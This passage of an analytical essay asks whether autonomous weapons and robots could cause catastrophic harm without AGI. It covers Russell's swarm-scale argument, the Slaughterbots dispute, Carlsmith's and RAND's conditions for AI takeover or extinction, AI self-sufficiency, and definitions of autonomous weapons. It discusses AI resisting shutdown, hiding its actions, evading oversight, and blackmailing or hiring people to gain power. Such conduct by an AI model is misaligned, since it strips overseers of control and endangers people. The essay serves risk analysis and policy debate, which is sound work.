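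The last column is too favorable to the attacker, because somebody has to charge, arm and set out the drones. If one person can prepare 100 a day, then 100,000 drones take 1,000 days of work, or 200 days for a team of five. But the team can do that work in advance and in secret, whereas pilots have to work during the attack.

Pilots could also fly one drone after another. If each flight took half an hour, 1,000 pilots could use up 100,000 drones in 50 hours, but defenders would have two days to respond. Autonomy lets a small group use all the drones at once.

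A large force also contains people who may refuse to take part. Scharre made this point in the Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020). When communist governments fell in eastern Europe, some security forces refused to fire on their fellow citizens, although Chinese troops did fire in the Tiananmen Square massacre. A dictator with autonomous weapons would need far fewer people to agree.

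### Russell's evidence to the House of Lords

Russell told the Lords committee that one person or a small group could launch as many autonomous weapons as they could afford, perhaps tens of thousands and conceivably millions. He said an attack of that size would be as lethal as a hydrogen bomb, but the weapons would spread as small arms do. About 100 million AK-47s are in non-government hands. He imagined that an autonomous weapon could eventually cost as little as a land mine, which sells for about £6.

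He also argued that such weapons would be more useful than nuclear ones, because an attacker could select victims by ethnicity, gender or age and would not leave a radioactive wasteland behind. In his *Issues in Science and Technology* essay, he wrote that casualties could rise smoothly from ten to a thousand to a hundred thousand, with no obvious point at which everyone would see that a catastrophe had begun. He imagined a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, and a shipping container that holds a million of them.

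Russell thinks an autonomous weapon's software is easier to build than a self-driving car's. He told the committee that a car needs "eight 9s of reliability", or 99.999999%, while a weapon typically needs one 9, or 90%, and perhaps less. That allows the weapon a failure rate ten million times higher. A car has to know how to respond to a policeman and a flock of sheep on the same road. If a weapon gets confused and hits nothing, its owner loses only that weapon.

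An attacker can also make up for unreliable weapons by sending more of them. Russell's essay suggests sending three if each works 80% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so at least one works 99.2% of the time. This calculation doesn't hold if the failures have a common cause, such as a pattern that fools the software in all three.

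The price is the weakest number in the evidence. Nobody was selling an autonomous armed drone for £6, which was Russell's guess at what one might cost if mass-produced. At that price, 100,000 weapons would cost £600,000, which a small group might raise. At £1,000 each they would cost £100 million, and only a government or a very rich militia could buy them. "As many as they can afford" might therefore mean a great many or very few.

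Russell conceded that the Islamic State group (ISIS) could not have set up a factory to produce millions of these weapons. He said it could convert small numbers of civilian drones, as it did with piloted ones, but would gain no particular advantage from making them autonomous. He thought human pilots would be more effective at small scale for the foreseeable future. He had told Crowder the same in 2017, when he defined "small scale" as a few dozen drones.

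He expects the danger to come from mass production, and he wants a treaty to control the physical weapons. He thinks controlling the software is probably futile, because much of what a weapon would need is already public.

### How the two arguments pull apart

The incompetence argument is mainly a warning to armies that want to obey the law, while the scale argument is mainly about people who don't. For example, a group that intends to kill everyone in a town doesn't need software that can recognise civilians.

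A drone that can reliably tell men from women, or one ethnic group from another, is less likely to hit the wrong person but more useful for a selective massacre. Better recognition software therefore cannot answer both the argument about mistaken targets and the argument about massacres, and someone who finds one unconvincing still has to deal with the other.

However, incompetence can do more harm when there are many drones. In the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Kallenborn, a researcher on unconventional weapons, pointed out that even a very low error rate produces many errors among 10,000 drones. At 1%, 100 of them would go wrong. If the drones share information, the result could be much worse, because one drone can pass its mistake to all the others.

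In Gulf News' *It's not too late to save the world from killer robots*, Walsh repeated that stupid AI worried him most and also called autonomous weapons future weapons of mass destruction. Russell, Tegmark and Walsh emphasize scale in *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons*, describing cheap micro-robots that could kill thousands of people anonymously.

### The dispute over "Slaughterbots"

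In 2017 Russell turned the scale argument into a short film, "Slaughterbots", because he felt that officials did not understand it. A senior US defence official had assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the computer system in the *Terminator* films. In the film, a chief executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, flies to the person's head and sets off a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers then use such drones to kill politicians and students. The film premiered that November at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and millions of people watched it online.

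Scharre replied that December in an article, which his think tank, CNAS, summarises in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He agreed that a world in which terrorists could release swarms of killer drones would be terrible, but he called the film "very much science fiction", though his doubts were not about the software. In remarks quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), he said the technology for turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons was already too widespread to stop, and he compared the danger to terrorists driving cars into crowds.

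He objected to four other assumptions in the film: that governments would mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence would exist, that governments could not keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists could organise large coordinated attacks. He said these ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". The US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and ensnare small drones, and he thought chicken wire could stop the ones in the film.

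Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark wrote a joint reply, which the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes at length. Tegmark had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which paid for the film. On production, they cited the Switchblade, an American drone with a wingspan of 0.6 metres that its makers designed to attack people. It was already mass-produced and came with a launcher that could fire several at once. It still needed a radio link to an operator, but the Pentagon was funding research into drones that could hunt in groups with little or no radio contact. In 2016, three US fighter jets had released 103 small unarmed drones that coordinated their own flight.

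This reply deals fairly well with Scharre's point about what governments want. Even if a government doesn't intend to build a weapon of mass destruction, someone else can turn a drone built for killing soldiers on civilians. The reply is weaker on how terrorists would get the drones. It notes that ISIS had an estimated budget of $2 billion in 2015, probably enough for millions of weapons "if they were available on the black market", but Scharre was mainly disputing that they would be available. Since Russell accepts that ISIS could not have made the weapons itself, the disagreement is about whether governments and companies will produce them in huge numbers and then lose control of some.

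On defences, the four authors cited the German bombing of Britain in the Second World War. They wrote that after nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties, British countermeasures were no more than 1.5% effective, even though the British had a very strong reason to improve them. The example shows that a determined government can fail to develop effective defences for nine months, but it doesn't show that small drones will stay ahead of defences permanently. Russell also told Crowder that the US Navy's laser could shoot down one fairly large drone at a time, and he doubted that it would work against a large swarm. Fighting drones with drones would mean stationing defensive drones almost everywhere that someone might attack.

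### What events have borne out

Russell was right that the basic technology was close. When he presented the film in Geneva, the Russian ambassador objected that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. The Turkish company STM had unveiled the Kargu drone earlier that year. The current version is the size of a dinner plate and carries about three pounds of explosive. STM advertised the Kargu as able to attack people autonomously using face recognition. Turkey later denied that it had ever been autonomous, but Russell told the Lords committee that he had kept copies of the advertisements.

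Three years after the film, a sceptical commenter on the forum post *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* noted that nobody seemed to be publicly developing such drones, which suggested that they were not so easy or useful. The Kargu's advertisements count against that, although it is much bigger than the film's drones. But the commenter had a point about speed. In 2017 Russell had guessed that a wartime crash programme could produce the film's weapon in under two years. By 2023 he was explaining that progress had been so slow because governments were afraid of breaking the laws of war and the best AI researchers refused to work on algorithms that decide to kill.

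The prediction about mass production has come true for small armed drones, but mostly for remotely piloted ones. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in October 2025, Scharre said there were certainly tens of thousands of drones on the front lines in Ukraine. People controlled most of them remotely, and the drones did not cooperate with each other. He expected swarms that coordinate their own attacks to arrive over the next several decades.

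A country at war can train many pilots and does not have to fly every drone at once, which qualifies Russell's claim that nobody can use human pilots for tens of thousands of weapons. The pilot shortage that autonomy would solve is mainly a problem for small groups, or for an army that wants to attack everywhere in the same hour. Armies also have a separate reason to remove the pilot, since a drone that needs no radio link keeps working when the enemy jams the signal.

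Neither side has clearly won the argument about defences. Russell told the committee that piloted drones were making trenches less and less useful in Ukraine, and that he had read of soldiers needing to go underground. Going underground offers some protection, but it is much harder on the defender than putting up chicken wire. Scharre's doubts about terrorists have held up better. No attack like the one in the film has come to light, and the large drone forces of the past few years have belonged to governments.

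### Which levels of harm the arguments reach

Both arguments count against the necessity claim at level 2, wrongful or mass killing by a weapon its owners launched. Without AGI, a Harpy could kill people wrongfully by destroying a school because of the radar on its roof, and a hundred thousand small drones released over a city could carry out a mass killing. Bundy also covers level 1, the isolated accident, with the example of a self-driving car that crashed in a situation it had not been prepared for.

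Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, classify autonomous weapons as misuse, in which people use AI to do harm and the system may work as designed. This classification fits the scale argument but fits the incompetence argument less well, because an army whose drones mistake farmers for soldiers may have been trying to obey the law.

At level 3, runaway behaviour, the incompetence argument applies if machines act faster than people can intervene. Scharre worries about a "flash war", in which opposing autonomous systems react to each other so quickly that a clash escalates before any commander can stop it. The systems would not need to understand what a war is for this to happen. Scharre compares a flash war to the flash crashes that trading algorithms have caused on stock markets. Exchanges now halt trading when prices move too violently, but no outside authority can pause the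 fighting between two armies.

The scale argument reaches level 3 only if the weapons also have a fault. Owners who launch 100,000 weapons and carry out the massacre they intended have not lost control of them. But if the weapons share a targeting error and have no radio link, nobody can call them back, and they will keep attacking the wrong people until they run out of targets, power or explosives. According to Russell, a Harpy can search an area for up to six hours, so the attacks could last for most of a day's fighting.

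Both arguments are about weapons that people design, build and choose to launch, so neither covers level 4, robots that sustain themselves and that nobody can stop. Scharre said in an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations that he did not expect robots to build and launch other robots on their own any time soon, and that "at some level a human is always involved".

Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people today. Killing that many would take 800 of Russell's shipping containers of weapons, even if every weapon killed someone. A dumb machine controlling nuclear missiles, Bundy's exception, could kill as many with far fewer weapons. In either case, the killing would end when the weapons ran out, unless people built more.

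## The view that a few specific abilities matter more than generality

A weapon that only people can rebuild is unlikely to stay out of their control for long. Several researchers have listed the abilities a machine would need to keep acting against people, as Brooks did with his three requirements. Most of the newer lists do not include general intelligence. If machines gain the listed abilities before AGI arrives, then dangerous autonomous robots do not require AGI. AGI will also not be enough to make robots dangerous in this way if those abilities arrive years after it.

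### Carlsmith's three conditions

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith asked what kind of AI system could take power from nearly all of humanity. He settled on systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

By Carlsmith's definition, a system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best people at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military and political strategy, hacking and persuasion. Many smaller systems working together can qualify, as long as they do almost the whole task without people.

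Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of an objective. People do this when they arrange a trip from New York to San Francisco and then go. Carlsmith thinks that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and some self-driving cars do it too. Thermostats and forest fires do not. A language model that writes a business plan on request does not either, unless it chooses its words to advance an objective of its own.

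Strategic awareness requires a much broader model of the world, including the effects of gaining or losing power over people. A system with this awareness could predict what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, about as well as a person could, and would use that prediction in its plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars lack it too, since they combine a fairly crude route map with short-term predictions about traffic. Such a car can't plan to disable its own off switch, though it might still run somebody over.

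Carlsmith combines the three conditions because he worries that a system meeting all of them might resist people's efforts to repair the damage it causes. Contamination from a nuclear meltdown, by contrast, is hard to clean up but does not resist the people cleaning it up. Power helps with almost any objective, so a system with a badly chosen objective could have a reason to hold on to power even if nobody had made it malicious. Dafoe and Russell had made a similar point against Etzioni, but they assumed a machine more intelligent than its makers.

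Carlsmith writes that his capability condition does not require AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence, because a system could be excellent at hacking and strategy but poor at most other things. He also thinks the usual contrast between AGI and narrow AI confuses the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them. He deliberately set his conditions low, and some systems that met them might not be very threatening. He had not heard of a capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubted that one exists.

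A defender of the necessity claim could object that strategic awareness itself requires broad knowledge. To predict how people would react to a machine that won't turn off, a system needs to know about law, politics, engineering and human psychology, and that is already a good part of what people mean by AGI. The objection has some force, but Carlsmith's conditions still require less than AGI. Under the definition used by Hendrycks and colleagues, an AI that could not process sound would fall short of AGI, but that would hardly stop it from breaking into a power company's computers. A system with no long-term memory would also fall short, but it probably couldn't carry out a plan lasting months. The gap between Carlsmith's conditions and AGI might therefore be small in practice, and researchers might reach both within the same few years.

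Carlsmith put the chance that such systems will be possible and affordable by 2070 at about 65%. In April 2021 he put the chance that they will cause an existential catastrophe by then at about 5%, an estimate he called highly unstable. A year later he raised it to more than 10%.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would have to get much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. A system could improve at all five without having a body or becoming good at most things people can do. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously, so the remaining gap is a matter of degree.

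### RAND's four requirements

In May 2025 the American think tank RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. They tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they doubted it could because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered.

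The researchers examined three scenarios. In one, an AI fires all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads that nine countries own. They concluded that some people would most likely survive, because there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

Extinction by disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the population. To cause extinction, the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The researchers could neither show that this was likely nor rule it out.

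The third scenario was deliberate heating of the planet. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, but some industrial gases are far more potent, and a few hundred megatons of them would leave people nowhere to live. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* reports that the researchers considered this a true extinction threat but found it unclear what AI would add.

From these scenarios they drew four things an AI would need:

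- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

The team concluded that an AI would need all four to succeed. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all of them, perhaps by accident.

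The list overlaps with Carlsmith's, since persuasion is one of his advanced capabilities and an AI that pursues extinction through several stages has to plan. Neither list includes skill at most human tasks. But an objective is not really an ability, since a person could supply it. And none of Carlsmith's conditions requires the AI to survive without people.

RAND's study considered only outcomes in which every human dies. Even a nuclear war that killed seven billion people would not have refuted its hypothesis. We can therefore learn little from its results about smaller catastrophes, or about scenarios in which people lose control but survive.

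Critics replied that taking control requires much less than killing everyone. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that had taken control could also decide much later whether to let people live, so the obstacles RAND found might only delay extinction.

The critics are right that control and extinction are different goals. An AI seeking control would not need the objective of extinction, and it would not need to survive without people, because the people it ruled could run the power stations. Only two of RAND's four requirements would remain. The Rotterdam example is less convincing because the Dutch surrendered to an army that had soldiers to occupy the country and officials to govern it. An AI would need robots or a great many collaborators to do that work.

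### Power, repair and spare parts

Robots that nobody can stop, the fourth level of harm, would have to survive without people, which is the hardest RAND requirement to meet. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, discussed this difficulty in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The post was a reply to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everybody on Earth falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts argued that the AI would probably lose that conflict too, because it would struggle to survive without people.

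An AI runs on chips in data centres, which need a constant supply of electricity. People operate the power plants, replace failed parts of the grid, and manufacture the replacements. The chips last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with a few key companies around the world at each step. Much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten and passes from engineer to engineer, and organisations that tried to copy it have struggled.

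AI Impacts considered several objections. The AI might work everything out for itself, but its future would then depend on skills it had never tried. If it tried them first, people would notice it making semiconductors or running its own power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying. It could persuade or enslave the engineers it needed, but they live in many countries and it would need nearly all of them.

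An AI might also not care about surviving. AI Impacts replied that the usual argument for why an AI would kill everyone assumes it has long-term goals, which it would have to survive to pursue. Without such goals, it would have less reason to kill anyone. AI Impacts acknowledged that this doesn't rule out an AI killing everyone, since some people commit murder and then suicide, and an AI might do the equivalent.

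One reader complained that the post never tried to solve the problem from the AI's side and so missed obvious partial solutions such as stockpiling. An AI that inherited a million chips, each good for six years of use, and needed only 10,000 at a time would have enough for 600 years. That estimate is too high, because idle electronics also age and a very capable model may need more than 10,000 chips, but it suggests that chip factories are not the most urgent problem. A burnt-out transformer could stop the data centre in the first week, and spare chips wouldn't fix that. Some optimists about AI's chances imagine it restarting from one chip, a solar panel and a remote-controlled robot that scavenges parts to build more robots. Others expect the scavenged machines to fail within weeks or months once the industry behind them is gone.

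The claim that people would notice the AI practising now looks weaker, since companies may pay for the practice. An AI that ran a chip factory on its owners' orders would acquire the skills openly. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, expects AI companies and chip factories to race to automate their own operations as soon as AI can do the work, because that would be faster and cheaper. According to Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects enormous pressure to build an economy of robots run by superintelligence, because the first to do so would gain huge economic and military advantages.

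In January 2026, Cotra proposed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, replacing the vague milestone of AGI with "self-sufficient AI". She defined it as a population of AI systems, with all their chips, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. At first the robots would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings. Later they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. To keep growing, they would eventually need new science. This is a higher standard than level 4, which requires robots to sustain themselves but not to multiply without limit.

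Self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI might be able to run a power station while people still ran all of them, and if those people died, it might not be able to build robots in time to replace them. So AGI could exist for years without being self-sufficient, even if it were skilled at physical work.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. He bases this partly on Starship's delivery robots, which he saw working well on a university campus six years earlier. They still aren't everywhere, even though they needed no major breakthrough.

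Cotra and Lee disagree most about robot bodies. Cotra suspects that today's humanoids are useless mainly because their software is poor, in which case better AI could quickly make existing machines useful. Lee thinks their hands are not good enough, and he worries even more about wear, since a robot may need a new elbow motor after a week while a human body can work for decades.

The number of robots in service depends heavily on how quickly they wear out. Companies now make perhaps 10,000 humanoids a year. If production doubled every year, it would pass ten million a year after ten years. At that rate, about 100 million would eventually be in service at once if each lasted ten years, but fewer than 200,000 if each lasted a week. Both forecasters could therefore see the same rapid growth in production and draw opposite conclusions from it until they knew how long the robots lasted.

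Lee also raised the problem of unwritten knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra answered that companies will train AI on these jobs because chip production is so valuable, and that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and learn by trial and error. Her second answer supports the necessity claim, since learning an unfamiliar job that way is close to what many researchers mean by general intelligence.

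Cotra and Lee agreed more about how many people AI still needs. Cotra guessed tens of millions today, and Lee did not object. She asked him to imagine a small workforce wearing cameras and earpieces and taking instructions from an AI. He thought such a society might be technically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, but that it would take far more than the thousand workers she suggested. Mines, forests and telephone poles are spread out, and each needs somebody nearby for the 1% of the job that the machine can't do. Cotra wants researchers to track how many people AI needs, because once that number falls to a few thousand, an AI might get by with people it had coerced or who had chosen to help it.

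### Harm through people and computer networks

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in the Cold Takes post *AI could defeat all of us combined* that a capable AI might not need robots at all. He compared a large population of AIs to a rapidly growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thought people would be right to worry about them even though they couldn't touch anything on Earth. Karnofsky assumed "merely human-level" AI, so his version of the argument still relies on something like AGI.

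Carlsmith regards robots and automated factories as one resource among several that an AI might use to gain power. He thinks they would be especially useful because they are easier to control than anything that depends on human workers. But the AI might also steal or earn money, break into computers, rent processing power and pay people to do things. It could persuade or blackmail those who would not work for money. Carlsmith stresses that an AI would meet resistance at every step. For example, hacking skill that would defeat the defences of 2021 might not work against later ones.

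Researchers had designed a glove that records touch and hand position in order to train robots. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that a rogue AI might pay people to wear such gloves, so that they could do physical work for it while supplying data about how hands move. The recordings would help with the shortage of touch data that Brooks described in 2025.

An AI that relies on people for physical work could do great damage while robots remain clumsy, so the poor state of robot hands is only partly reassuring. But the people it hires could stop it by quitting, talking to the police or pulling out a plug. In RAND's disease scenario, according to The Sociable, the AI needs either human help or generally capable robots, and the human help disappears as people die. An AI could therefore take control with human help, but it would need such robots to keep operating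 after humanity was gone.

### Robots that obey the wrong person

Robots can also be dangerous because they follow orders. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a second RAND paper, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that an attacker might take over millions of other people's robots with a single software update. The attacker could be a criminal, a foreign state or an AI that no one controls.

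The worst cases in the paper combine AGI with a robot that can move around, manipulate objects skillfully and run the AGI on its own computer. The onboard computer matters because a robot that gets its instructions by radio may stop when somebody cuts the link. Vermeer and colleagues note that a hacked Roomba can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. They recommend giving each robot only the abilities its job requires, and one rule they consider would allow only narrow AI in robot controllers.

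Some of these scenarios don't depend on AGI, though AGI makes them worse. A hacker who found a flaw shared by a million self-driving cars could make many of them crash without software any more general than what the cars already had. Even though the hacker would have full control, the attack would count as runaway behaviour because the owners could not stop the cars in time.

The people giving the orders may also be the robots' rightful owners. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group seize a country. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who may refuse, as Scharre pointed out. AI systems could take over their work. These systems might be loyal to one leader by design, or somebody might have built a hidden loyalty into them.

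The coup argument mostly concerns AI that is better than human experts at skills such as strategy and weapons design, so the full argument does not show that a narrow system would be enough. A ruler who already holds office may not need AI that capable. To keep crowds off the streets, the robots have to move around a city, recognise people and use force when ordered. They don't need to make their own plans, and strategic awareness might even make them less useful to the ruler. This would be harm at the second level, because the machines would be doing exactly what their owners want.

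An AI that helps someone seize power might not stay obedient, either. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that a person who seizes power this way has to trust the AI to carry out the coup and can't easily use other people to keep it in check. An AI with goals of its own could then keep the power for itself. Cotra sees some protection in the number of people AI depends on, but that protection would shrink if a ruler replaced soldiers and engineers with robots, because those people could have refused to help the ruler or the AI.

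### Which level of harm needs which ability

The table shows how each ability from these arguments relates to the four levels of harm. "Helps" means that an ability makes the harm worse or more likely but is not required for it.

| Ability | 1. Isolated accident | 2. Wrongful or mass killing | 3. Runaway behaviour | 4. Self-sustaining robots nobody can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough force to hurt someone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
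| Selecting targets | No | Yes, however crudely | No | Helps |
| Agentic planning | No | No | Helps | Probably |
| Strategic awareness | No | No | Helps | Probably |
| Persuasion and concealment | No | No | Helps | Probably, at first |
| Control of other machines | No | Helps | Helps | Probably |
| Skilled manipulation | No | Helps | Helps | Yes |
| Finding power and making repairs | No | No | Helps | Yes |
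| Making chips and new robots | No | No | No | Yes, eventually |

The entries in the column for runaway behaviour depend on how long the behaviour lasts. A sentry gun that fires until its battery dies needs nothing below the first row. To stay out of control for a month, a machine would have to recharge and probably hide or defend itself. To last several years, it would need nearly everything in the last column, unless people maintained it. An AI that ruled through coerced engineers would fall between the last two levels, because nobody could stop it but it could not sustain itself.

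"Probably" appears in the last column because living things sustain themselves without planning. Carlsmith mentions pathogens and computer viruses, which spread and resist removal without a strategy. A machine that copied itself the way a bacterium does could in principle reach level 4 with little or no intelligence, and Cotra thinks a superintelligent AI might some day design one. Robots made of motors, steel and silicon break down in too many different ways to sustain themselves like this, so Cotra expects them to need general-purpose skills to handle unforeseen repairs.

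## How governments' definitions of autonomous weapons decide the question

To regulate autonomous weapons, governments also have to decide how much a machine must be able to do before it counts as one. They have argued about this for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Some official definitions have been so strict that only something close to AGI could meet them. Under such a definition, the necessity claim is true of autonomous weapons regardless of what existing weapons can do.

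### The British definition, 2011 to 2022

From 2011, British military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". An officer might tell such a system to keep supplies out of a town, and it would work out that it had to watch two roads and a railway bridge. Stuart Russell told the Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that Britain classed any weapon following an identifiable set of rules as merely "automated". He thought this category included most of what other countries call autonomous weapons.

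Under this definition, ministers could renounce autonomous weapons without giving anything up. In 2013 Lord Astor said that the Ministry of Defence had "no intention of developing systems that operate without human intervention". When AI researchers asked the government to consider a ban in 2016, the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, replied that nobody had yet built a fully autonomous system and that nobody was likely to "for many years, if at all". He also said it was "too soon to ban something we simply cannot define". Fallon's two statements are hard to reconcile, because he needed some definition to know that no such system existed. His first statement was almost certain to be true under the definition his ministry used.

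In April 2018, a House of Lords committee on AI called the definition "clearly out of step" with the rest of the world and wanted the government to change it within eight months, according to *Lords AI committee*, a response by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons. The committee also feared an "ill-considered drift into increasingly autonomous weaponry". Under the definition, the armed forces could have bought a weapon that chose its own targets, and the government could still have said truthfully that Britain had no autonomous weapons.

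The UK government took four years to drop the phrase about higher-level intent, publishing a policy without it in 2022. In that policy, it rejects systems that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The campaign group Article 36 welcomed the change in *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"* but objected that these words could mean almost anything. The policy did not limit how long or over what area a weapon may search, or specify whether a machine may fire on people.

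Russell told the Lords in June 2023 that a government has "defined the empty set" if it starts from a very demanding definition, such as one requiring human-level intelligence. Negotiators can add conditions to narrow a ban based on a broad definition, but adding them achieves nothing if no weapon meets the definition. He spoke as if Britain still used the old wording, which it had dropped a year earlier, so his remark describes British policy from 2011 to 2022 better than policy in 2023.

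The old British category of autonomous weapons may no longer be empty. A general-purpose model can turn a broad instruction into a plan, so a drone controlled by one might satisfy a generous reading of "understanding higher-level intent" without AGI. On a stricter reading, which requires the drone to understand intent as an officer does, the category probably stays empty until AGI arrives. Whether the ministry calls a drone autonomous or automated does not change the harm it can do.

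### China's five characteristics

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones and proposes banning only the unacceptable ones. These have at least five characteristics:

- they carry enough explosive, or some other means, to kill;
- they carry out an entire task without human intervention or control;
- nobody can stop them once they have started;
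- they kill and injure regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets;
- they learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond what people expected.

The paper suggests a legal ban on weapons with all five characteristics, so the ban would not cover a weapon that lacks any one of them. A manufacturer could avoid the ban by fitting an off switch. The ban would also not cover a weapon that killed everyone in a town and that nobody could call back, if its software stayed the same.

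Armies would give up very little under such a ban, because the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons and few commanders would want a weapon that they could not stop and that might attack their own troops. On the four levels of harm, the weapon China calls unacceptable is a machine capable of runaway behaviour (level 3) that can also learn. The ban would not cover mass killing by a weapon that obeys its owners (level 2).

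The part of China's definition closest to AGI is "evolution", its term for the ability to learn and expand. A drone that improved its recognition of tanks after every flight would be learning, but it would still only find tanks. To evolve in China's sense, it would have to gain functions that nobody expected, for example by teaching itself to cut power lines. Morris and colleagues hold that AGI must be able to learn new tasks, so an evolving weapon would meet one requirement for AGI. But it could still be very bad at law, conversation and arithmetic, so the criterion does not require AGI. It does exclude any weapon whose abilities are fixed when it leaves the factory. China itself asked for more specific tests of autonomy and evolution.

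In the same paper, an acceptable weapon always stays under human control, and people can suspend it at any time. A loitering munition with fixed software and no radio link does not meet the definition of an unacceptable weapon, because it does not evolve, but it is not acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it.

### Definitions based on what a weapon does

The United States uses a much broader definition. Its Directive 3000.09, which replaced the Pentagon policy that Scharre's team wrote, covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Sari (2026), a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, points out that the directive defines an operator as a person. Approval by a second machine would therefore not count as intervention.

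The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, also defines autonomous weapons by their function. It wants to ban those that are unpredictable and those that target people directly. For the rest, the ICRC (2026) proposes limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes that the ban on targeting people cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording is very close to the definition of a mine in the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The ban would therefore include weapons with sensors as simple as a tripwire, which need almost no intelligence.

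A group of government experts has negotiated a definition for the CCW. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), covers an integrated combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand, or if it only damages objects on a particular mission.

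The December draft also covers stopping and learning, but in its rules for weapons that already count as autonomous. Under those rules, states should make sure that people can deactivate a weapon in time, or that it destroys or disables itself, and that it cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, including by learning during the mission. Under China's proposal, a ban would apply only to weapons that cannot be stopped, can evolve, and have the three other characteristics.

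The experts struggled to choose the definition's verbs, dropping "identify" in May 2025 and restoring it in December. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari argues that the verbs are the wrong thing to focus on, because people and machines share the work of selecting a target. With the Harpy, people decide that hostile radars are lawful targets, compile the database of signals and set how close a match must be, but the weapon picks the particular radar. Sari's test is whether a person or the weapon chooses the specific object. A person can establish in advance that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but not that the object a sensor later detects is a rocket launcher.

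The experts' final report, of September 2026, draws nearly the same line. Before the group adopted the report, the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record the group's agreed understanding that the definition depends on what a weapon "is capable of", according to a United Nations transcript. The group had considered basing the definition on a weapon's main function or the purpose of its design, and had rejected both. A manufacturer therefore cannot exempt a weapon that can attack without an operator by saying that it is meant to be used with one.

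The definition excludes a weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the "specific group of targets", such as a particular enemy formation. It still covers a weapon if they have only named a class of targets and the machine decides which members of that class to attack.

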